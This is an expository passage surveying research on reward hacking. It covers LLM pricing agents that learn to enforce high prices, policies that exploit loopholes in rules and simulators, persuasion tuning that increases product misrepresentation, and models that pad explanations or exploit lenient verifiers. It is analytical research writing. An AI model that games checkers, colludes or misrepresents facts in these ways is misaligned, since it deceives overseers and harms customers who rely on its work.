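Economists distinguish a cartel from a market that merely has high prices by asking what happens to a member that cheats by undercutting the others. Undercutting wins customers, so a cartel lasts only if the other members respond in a way that makes it unprofitable. If nobody undercuts, economists cannot tell from prices whether anyone would respond.

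Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market and force one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. The original and the copy then continue with the same random numbers, so a difference in the other firm's prices is almost certainly a response to the cut. Even a firm that only maximises its current profit would lower its own price by 29% to 44% of the cut. The high price counts as enforced if the other firm lowers its price by more than that and the firm that made the cut ends up worse off.

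They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. These are the results from the first run of each kind, with the gain measured in units of one period's competitive profit:

| Rival in training | Price against its own copy | Share of a 10% cut that the copy follows | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model (self-play) | 1.50 | 0% | −0.08 |
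| Repeats the model's last price | 2.00 | 0% | +0.39 |
| Often undercuts the monopoly price | 2.00 | 100% | −0.18 |

Self-play taught the model to add 0.50 to its cost and ignore the other firm. The resulting price was close to the competitive price, so rewarding profit did not by itself lead to high prices. The model had learned only a fixed markup. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, the competitive markup rose to 4.73, but the model still added 0.50.

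The second rival matched every price cut one period later, so the model learned that cutting its price was unprofitable. But this rival never cut first, so the model never learned to respond to a cut. Two copies of the model therefore both charged 2.00, although either could have profited by undercutting the other.

The third rival normally charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. The model learned to match these cuts because doing so was immediately profitable. When two copies of the model competed, each punished the other's undercutting by matching it, as it had learned to do with this rival, and this kept the price high.

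This happened in four of nine training runs with different random seeds, though only narrowly in two of them. In three other runs, the copies also charged 2.00 and matched the price cut, but cutting the price was still profitable. In the last two, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. With so few runs, the true share of such runs could be from 14% to 79%.

The enforcement was also weak. A 10% cut from 2.00 gains 0.395 in the first period, and costs 0.434 in the next, when the other firm matches it. If the two firms then keep passing the cut back and forth, and a firm values next period's profit at $\delta$ times this period's, the cut loses money only if

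$$0.434\,\delta > 0.395, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta > 0.91$$

Training used a $\delta$ of 0.9 and the main test used 0.95, so a 10% cut was near the break-even point. Cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable even when the other firm matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money.

The last two rows of the table show most clearly why high prices alone do not prove collusion. Both pairs charge the same prices and earn almost the same profit, about 1.5 times the competitive level, but only one pair punishes undercutting. Before training, the same model misjudged the market. It charged even more, typically 8.60, and earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

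Customers pay 36% more than the competitive price in either case, but the distinction affects what a regulator should do. A single firm could undo unenforced high prices by cutting its own, but if the high prices are enforced, the other firms would punish it for doing so.

A model can also miss a more profitable form of punishment. Against the rival that often undercut, the best response was a price war, which cost money at first but stopped the cheating for ten periods. In each of the nine runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely for GRPO to strengthen it. When Tran and Yu made one in ten of these responses a price war, the model learned to wage it in all four runs.

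### Loopholes in written rules

A policy can also defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 72 simulated institutions in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 used real rules from before authorities closed known loopholes, 20 used invented rules with planted loopholes, and 20 moved those same invented rules to fictional worlds.

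A 30-billion-parameter policy read the rules and the scoring criteria, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. Its task was to score highly, with no mention of loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned the plan into a list of permitted actions, worked out their effects from a fixed description of the institution, and calculated the score. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, so the policy had to find another way to score.

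The main measure was recall, the share of the loopholes' known repairs for which at least one plan had exploited the corresponding gap. The loopholes included gaming a threshold, exploiting a vague definition, and moving costs beyond the period that a rule measures. Each method had the same budget of 60 plans per institution:

| Method | Historical rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
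| Repeated sampling without training | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Prompting with the new rules, no training | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

On the historical rules, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, compared with 54% for repeated sampling. The model could therefore already find most of the same loopholes before reinforcement learning. Its pretraining text may well have included articles about these loopholes and their repairs.

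The invented rules are a better test of discovery, and the advantage mostly disappears there. Training did no better than evolutionary search on the invented rules, and did worse than simple sampling in the fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues point out that each invented system is built around its planted loophole, which leaves less to find afterwards. They also report that a policy trained only on the historical rules did over 15 points better on both invented sets than policies trained directly on them. But that figure is for the best of several saved versions, so it may be too high.

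Because the experiment relied so heavily on one language model, the policy may have exploited the simulator rather than the rules. Gemini also wrote the new rules and judged whether each plan matched a known repair. Liu and colleagues made three checks. Gemini's match judgments agreed with the human label on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, although the two initial annotators had agreed on only 83. In a separate sample, people accepted 89.8% of Gemini's translations of plans into actions. Finally, the policy's model correctly predicted which of two plans would score higher only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

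The first two checks make gross misreading unlikely. The third is less reassuring, because a policy can learn to exploit a scorer without being able to predict the scorer's verdict when asked. None of the three checks tests whether the fixed descriptions match real institutions, so a plan that scores well might fail with a real tax office or insurer.

The experiment also suggests that refusal training offers little protection. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked it outright to find a loophole, but almost never when they asked it to score highly under the same rules.

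### Misleading claims and worse service

In sales, the person who might be harmed also supplies the reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them in the roles of 20 different people. They then trained the model to imitate the version that most of this audience preferred. This was supervised fine-tuning rather than GRPO or a similar algorithm, but the selection still favoured whatever persuaded the audience.

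In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then looked for faults in messages about new products, candidates and stories. These are some of the results for that variant, including the change when the researchers described the audience by age, income and similar facts, without biographies:

| Model and fault | Before | After | Relative change | Second audience |
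|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, disinformation in posts | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% | −3% |
| Llama, encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% | +40% | +2% |
| Llama, misrepresenting products | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Qwen, populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | +12% | +22% |

The relative changes make small effects look large. The 14% rise in misrepresentation is about three more pitches in 1,024. The models were instructed to remain truthful, but in one example a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

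El and Zou's results are more mixed than their conclusion that competitive success consistently erodes alignment. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training. With the second audience, disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Misrepresentation and populism rose on average with both audiences, though it is debatable whether populism is a fault, since some candidates want it.

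It is also unclear how much of the increase came from competition. With the biographical audience, the Qwen model gained almost nothing in sales but still misrepresented products more often. El and Zou compared the tuned models with the originals. Comparing them with a model tuned on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of the audience's preferences from that of fine-tuning itself.

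*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison of this kind in an experiment without training. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions, answered arithmetic problems. Each earned 100 units per answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token it wrote. When a copy went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions adapted from those of one of the most profitable copies.

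Over 25 rounds, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Accuracy did not fall in the comparison runs, where replacement was random. The copies had no information about the payment rule, so they could not have deliberately given worse service in response to it. Short answers were more profitable and more often wrong, and the market did not penalize mistakes.

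### From simulated markets to real ones

Simulations can show that a profit reward is enough to produce a harmful strategy when that strategy is profitable. Spoofing can be profitable in real markets. Byrd reports that the US regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a $920 million settlement. But the simulated high-frequency traders never learned to distrust large bids, and the simulation had no regulator, so the simulated profit of $61,764 a day is not an estimate of what a real agent could earn.

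Real markets impose some penalties that the simulations leave out. Customers can return a product that does not match its description, and El and Zou note that real users may recognise and penalise invented facts. Legal penalties are less likely to change what a model learns, because they often arrive years after the conduct, and a reward based on a ten-day financial return would not include them.

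The best evidence that the simulated results carry over to people comes from a test of persuasion. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from its tuned version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The tuned version won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its result with the simulated audience. This supports the claim that the model became more persuasive to people, but it doesn't test whether false statements caused the gain or whether buyers would be satisfied after the product arrived.

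El and Zou point out that the gap between simulation and reality would narrow if AI agents did the shopping, because the real audience would then also be language models. The gap could narrow for pricing too if competing firms used copies of one model. Some of Tran and Yu's models enforced high prices in that situation, but whether they did depended heavily on the rival they had trained against. The four runs in nine are therefore weak evidence of how often commercial models would do the same.

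Tran and Yu caution against treating their results as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe. Their test could examine a particular system more directly, but only if the tester can copy the market. For a system already in use, they suggest simulating its market, or forcing price cuts and comparing the effects across similar real markets, which would give less precise results.

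## Why reward can rise while real performance falls

In several experiments described so far, a policy earned more reward while its work got worse by the standard its designers cared about. The theory covers when such a reversal can happen, what causes it during training and how large it can become.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. If $J$ stands for expected reward, there must be two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

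$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no fixed list of rooms earns more than another while being worth less, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless.

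The proxy stops being harmless once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, its average proxy reward and average true reward are both 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen every day, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

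A language model samples its outputs from a probability distribution, so in practice any verifier that accepts some wrong outputs is hackable, meaning that average reward can rise while accuracy falls. Correct answers and accepted wrong answers both get a reward of 1, so average reward depends only on how often outputs pass. A model that is right 30% of the time and otherwise fails averages 0.3, while one that is never right but passes 60% of the time averages 0.6.

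A reward is hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training never finds it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as flawed for undervaluing a policy that solves climate change, even though no agent would find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold for when a proxy reward counts as hackable. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is the model before training, a coding model trained on weak tests has not crossed the threshold if it ends up writing more correct patches than before, even if many of its passing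 patches are wrong.

### How accepted errors take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when training continues against a fixed verifier that accepts some errors. Let $p$ be the acceptance rate, the probability that an output passes, and let $q$ be the hacked share. If the verifier accepts every correct output, then

$$\text{correct outputs} = p(1-q), \qquad \text{accepted errors} = pq$$

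The average reward is simply $p$. The hacked share does not appear in it, so the training objective is indifferent between a correct output and an accepted error. The figures below are invented to show what this allows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 30% | 20% |
| Accepted errors | 10% | 60% |
| Rejected outputs | 60% | 20% |
| Average reward, $p$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
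| Hacked share, $q$ | 25% | 75% |

Reward doubles while correctness drops by a third. If the hacked share had stayed at 25%, doubling the acceptance rate would have raised correctness to 60%. If it had risen to 50%, correctness would still have improved, to 40%. The policy gets worse only if the hacked share passes 62.5%. In general, correctness changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

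A higher acceptance rate increases the number of correct outputs, but this number falls as hacks make up a larger share of the accepted outputs. Reward hacking occurs while that loss is larger than the gain from higher acceptance.

To find what moves $q$, Moya and colleagues compare the directions in which training would have to move the weights to favour each kind of output. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions that make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely. The hacked share grows when

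$$\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} > 0$$

Hack bias is never negative. It arises because accepted errors (wrong outputs that still earn reward) contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewarded outputs, so a larger share tends to grow further. Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs.

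In the simplest case, the policy has one prompt and three possible outputs, one of each kind, with a separate adjustable number for each. Leakage is then $-1$ and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if it already exceeds one half. Starting from the 25% in the table, it would fall, so training would begin by moving this policy towards correct answers.

A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, which can change the result. If one trick passes on thousands of problems, each success can make the model more likely to use it on the others, while correct solutions may have less in common and so reinforce each other less. Accepted errors could then grow from a small share, as the table requires.

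In toy decision problems, Moya and colleagues found that the effect of training on correctness depended on what share of accepted outputs were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness both improved. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that got only those two right. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its test outputs passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the model had already learned to copy hints during fine-tuning, this result shows that reinforcement learning can amplify an existing trick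 but doesn't show that it can discover a new one.

The theory assumes exact, continuous updates and a verifier that never rejects correct work. Answer checkers and test suites often reject correct work, so correctness can fall for that reason too.

A larger set of experiments supports the claim that the share of rollouts that use a loophole at the start of training does not determine the outcome. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the checker, and records the first step at which half of a run's rollouts used a loophole. Some policies that used the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The learning rate, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per prompt and chance also affected when a run reached it.

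The takeover happened earlier with more rollouts per prompt. One likely reason is that a larger group is more likely to include a rollout that uses a rare trick. If 1% of rollouts use the trick, about 15% of groups of 16 will include at least one of them, compared with about 47% of groups of 64.

### Selection on noise

Reward can also overstate progress even when no output involves a trick. Suppose an output's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent random error, each normally distributed with variance 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 outputs raises the score by about 2.5 on average.

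Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real:

$$\text{gain in quality} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

When quality and error have equal variances, half of the gain in score, or 1.25 units, is a real gain in quality. The other half is error, because outputs whose error raises their score are more likely to be selected. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs raises the score by about 4.6 units and quality by about 2.3. With noise of this kind, the score rises by more than quality does, but quality still rises, so a fall in quality needs another explanation.

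When the reward is a market return, the real part of a measured gain can be tiny. Suppose the true edges of different trades have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 8 points. If we pick the trade with the best result out of 16, its measured gain will be about 14 points on average, of which less than 0.01 points is real.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

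Very large errors in the reward are extremely rare if the errors are normally distributed. They are more common if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward even though they have almost no KL divergence from the original model and their true quality is no better.

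Suppose the error in the reward exceeds a large number $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The original model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such errors in 1% of its outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.15. With errors above one million, the policy gets the same gain by producing them once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Average quality hardly changes because nearly all the outputs are the same as before.

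If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 would be so rare that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000, which a KL penalty would easily prevent.

The theorem requires true quality to be light-tailed, and it shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. They doubt that error and quality are independent in real reward models, because text that exploits a reward model's errors may also be worse text.

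The two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text that scored unusually high on one of these models. If 1% of outputs had been the best text they found, the divergence would have been about 13 and average reward would have risen by only about 0.02.

A pass-or-fail check can't produce heavy-tailed rewards, because no output can earn more than 1. Neither can any other score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score. A raw market return has no upper limit, and Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

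The theorem is a better guide to training on recorded prices than to live trading, where it does not apply directly. The policy in the proof deliberately produces the outputs with extreme rewards, but a live trader cannot know which share is about to jump. A policy trained on recorded prices can learn which share soared, and a small change in its behaviour could then raise its reward a great deal. The theorem is especially relevant if the policy can use borrowed money or options to enlarge the extreme results.

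Capping the returns would rule out this failure but create another. Kwa and colleagues warn that the agent would have no reason to consider very large gains or losses. For example, a strategy that gains 1% nineteen times out of twenty and loses 40% the other time loses about 1% on average, but if the reward is capped at 1% in either direction, it appears to gain 0.9%. Standard GRPO has a similar effect because it divides by the standard deviation, which keeps every advantage in a group of eight between -2.65 and 2.65.

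### Over-optimisation curves for reward models

The best-known measurements of reward rising while quality falls come from learned reward models. Gao and colleagues needed more comparisons than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used comparisons labelled by the gold model to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

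They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score first rose and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

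Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy model. The constant $\alpha$ largely determines the early rise, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the gains shrink and reverse. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 outputs.

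Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. These predictions are stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Selection on noise can explain why the gold score rose less than the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops improving the answers.

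Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the fall. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. The experiment measured only the gap between the proxy and gold models, not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) confirmed parts of these findings, showing that over-optimisation also occurred in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, it found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve.

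*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the early rise. It treats optimisation as choosing among outputs whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. At a KL divergence of $K$ from the original model, quality can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Keeping the best of 16 outputs produces a divergence of 1.84, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Choosing with a perfect measure of quality would gain 1.77 standard deviations.

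The amount of training data sets another limit. With $M$ comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Moving the policy further than $\log M$ allows therefore brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gains. But for the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ without the square root fitted about as well. They selected and reweighted existing outputs instead of training a policy, so the test provides little evidence about effects that arise when training on one prompt changes the outputs for others.

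### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

The curves for reward models are smooth, but in other cases real performance can fall without warning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. As they made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular size.

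In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journey times but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road so that no other car had to brake. One stationary car hardly lowers the average speed when many others are moving, but it never finishes its journey, so the average journey time went up.

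Most of these proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even in trained agents that had hacked them. A developer who checked the correlation early in training would have been reassured. Because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, the result of five out of nine does not indicate how common the problem is. In the Atari game, larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true reward.

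Gao and colleagues found that model size had less effect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. But they compared only two sizes, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Gao and colleagues also did not think either model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model strategically.

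A sudden change can also occur when the policy gains no new ability. In the theory of Moya and colleagues, the natural way to track the hacked share $q$ is by its log odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If the log odds rise at a constant rate, the share takes slightly longer to go from 1% to 10% than from 10% to 50%. Someone watching only the share would see little change for a long time and then a rapid takeover.

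*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking also spread rapidly when the reward came from an automatic check. Models fine-tuned on examples that included some hacking initially hacked almost none of their tasks, but all of them learned to exploit the check within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In two of them, the hacking rate peaked between 80% and 90%. Most models that had not seen such examples had no strong tendency to hack and could still benefit from training on the imperfect reward.

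### What carries over to fixed checkers

The fall in the best-of-$n$ curve depends on a score that can keep rising as outputs get stranger, which a pass-or-fail score cannot do. In the earlier table, 30% of the policy's outputs are correct and 10% are errors that the check accepts. If we draw 16 outputs from that policy and choose at random among those that pass, at least one passes 99.97% of the time, and on average three-quarters of the passing outputs are correct. Correctness therefore rises from 30% to about 75%, and drawing more outputs would never lower it.

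The same is true of the policy that exactly maximises reward minus a KL penalty. As Aouad and colleagues note, this policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Correct outputs and accepted errors get the same reward, so their ratio on each prompt stays at three to one. The policy therefore still produces errors, but it cannot be correct less often than the original model.

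So with a fixed pass-or-fail check, correctness falls only if training departs from this optimum. This can easily happen, because replacing correct outputs with accepted errors does not lower the reward. A KL penalty discourages the replacement. In the table, the trained policy has a divergence of 0.77 from the original, while a policy with the same acceptance rate and the original three-to-one ratio would have one of 0.33. But with DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the extra divergence lowers the reward by only 0.0004, and many developers use no KL penalty.

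*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. A reward maps many different outputs to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. This applies to both reward models and fixed checkers.

Reward can also rise while quality falls in practice when rewards are computed automatically. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that work with both images and text, and had a separate judge, called an oracle, score the same outputs. In one run with a small model, reward rose steadily while the oracle's score fell. Hacks were more common among outputs whose reward had risen since before reinforcement learning than among outputs overall, as one would expect if training was making hacks more common.

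Many automatic rewards add several checks together, which gives the policy more ways to earn reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for correct answers, searching, citing sources and using the right format. The agent learned to collect the points that didn't depend on correct answers. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9% on questions outside the training set. Doubling the maximum output length did not stop the decline, which suggests that the structure of the reward caused it.

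## Which errors in a reward do the most damage

When a reward adds up several imperfect checks, as the search agent's did, it is hard to tell how much harm each flaw causes. To measure the harm, researchers need a task where they can compute the true reward of every output. They can then introduce one known error and track both the true reward and the flawed one during training.

### A task with an exact true reward

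In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from access-control rules, which computer systems use to allow or block requests. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, whether the user has logged in, and whether the message contains personal data. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out the decision for every one.

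The model reads a request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in a few sentences. A program lists the features that the explanation cites and compares them with the minimal sufficient reasons. Each of these is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, with none to spare. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited features that belong to any such reason. Recall, $R$, is the share of a reason that the explanation covers, counting the reason it covers best. The true reward is

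$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. In one example, the system blocked an intern who had not logged in from emailing personal data and passwords to a public address. The explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered. Precision was therefore 3/8, recall was 1, and the true reward was 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps with either the exact reward or one of seven kinds of faulty verifier. They also scored every rollout in every run with the exact reward, but these scores did not affect training in the runs that used a faulty verifier.

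### Selection error

Before training, each verifier was tested on how well it ranked a set of prepared explanations. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two outputs whose true rewards differ, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking has a selection error of 0, and random guessing has 0.5.

A verifier can be inaccurate and still have no selection error. If it scores every explanation 0.3 too low, their order stays the same, and GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's mean. Arunkumar and colleagues separately recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

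The model began with an average true reward of 0.73 on 96 test requests, whose rules it never trained on. Two numbers in a cell are from two runs:

| Reward in training | Selection error | Average bias | True reward at the end | Steps without an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.84, 0.91 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.21 | High | 0.67, 0.64 | 68, 51 |
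| Recall, with no deduction for extra features | 0.19 | High | 0.69 | 75 |
| Decision only | 0.45 | High | 0.71 | 137 |
| Exact, with 5% noise | 0.08 | Low | 0.82 | 0 |
| Exact, with 15% noise | 0.19 | Low | 0.68, 0.65 | 0 |
| Exact, with 30% noise | 0.35 | Low | 0.64 | 0 |
| One access rule missing | 0.07 | Low | 0.88, 0.84 | 16, 4 |
| Similar features merged | 0.04 | Slightly high | 0.84, 0.81 | 9, 12 |
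| AI judge lists the cited features | 0.09 | Low | 0.87 | 26 |

### Padding, saturation, dilution and harmless error

Arunkumar and colleagues group the results into four patterns. The sufficiency check led to padding, because an explanation that cites nearly every feature is certain to include those that settle the decision, and the check does not penalize the extra features. In the first run, the proxy reward reached 0.94 on the test requests while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The recall check had a similar effect, with a proxy reward of 0.97 and a true reward of 0.69. The padded explanations were no longer than before, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the problem.

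The decision-only check saturated because nearly every rollout stated the right decision. Whole groups earned the maximum reward, so every advantage was zero, and 137 of the 150 steps left the model unchanged. The damage was mostly missed improvement, since the true reward ended at 0.71, close to where it started, while training on the exact reward reached 0.87 on average.

The noisy verifiers randomly changed whether each feature counted as cited. At 15% noise, this altered the list of cited features for about 80% of rollouts, because each rollout has ten features that can flip. Arunkumar and colleagues call the result dilution, which understates the damage, since with 15% or 30% noise the model ended below its starting point, about as low as with padding. However, the noisy verifiers gave rewards of about 0.5 or less, which would worry a developer, whereas the sufficiency check gave a near-perfect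 score.

The last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm. The verifier with one access rule missing gave scores that were more than 0.3 too low on average, but the model trained on them did about as well as with the exact reward. The verifier still mostly ranked explanations correctly, which is what GRPO needs.

The recall check and the 15% noise had the same selection error and similar final results, but the recall check changed the model on only half of the steps. Each of its updates therefore did more damage. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the true reward lost compared with exact training:

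$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \times \text{selection error} \times \text{share of steps with an update}$$

The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547 \approx 0.21$, and the measured loss was 0.20. The constant is probably higher for optimistic verifiers because they can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while pessimistic ones mostly fail to reward good work.

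### What did not replicate

The formula describes 13 completed runs, but its constants did not fit new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in another framework and repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times, varying the settings and sometimes using a different small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency check lowered the true reward in all ten repeats, and in seven the drop was more than two standard errors above zero. But the drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. The formula had predicted a drop of 0.31 for the first repeat, but the measured drop was 0.08.

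They tested several explanations for the smaller losses, including the number of trainable weights and the numerical precision, but none accounted for them. Optimistic verifiers again had the higher constant, but the ratio between the two constants could be anywhere from 1 to 10.5. Noise did much less harm than before, causing a loss of at most 0.07 even at the 30% level. The decision-only check caused a loss of 0.02 in one run and 0.09 in another, as much as padding, so a model can still change when its reward is saturated.

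The team also tried 14 real access-control rule sets. The verifiers' rankings were about as reliable as before, but the task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal on 85 of 150 steps, and no verifier did measurable harm. The experiment therefore supports using selection error as an early warning, at least for small models explaining rule-based decisions, but not as a way to predict the size of the damage.

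### When random errors only slow learning

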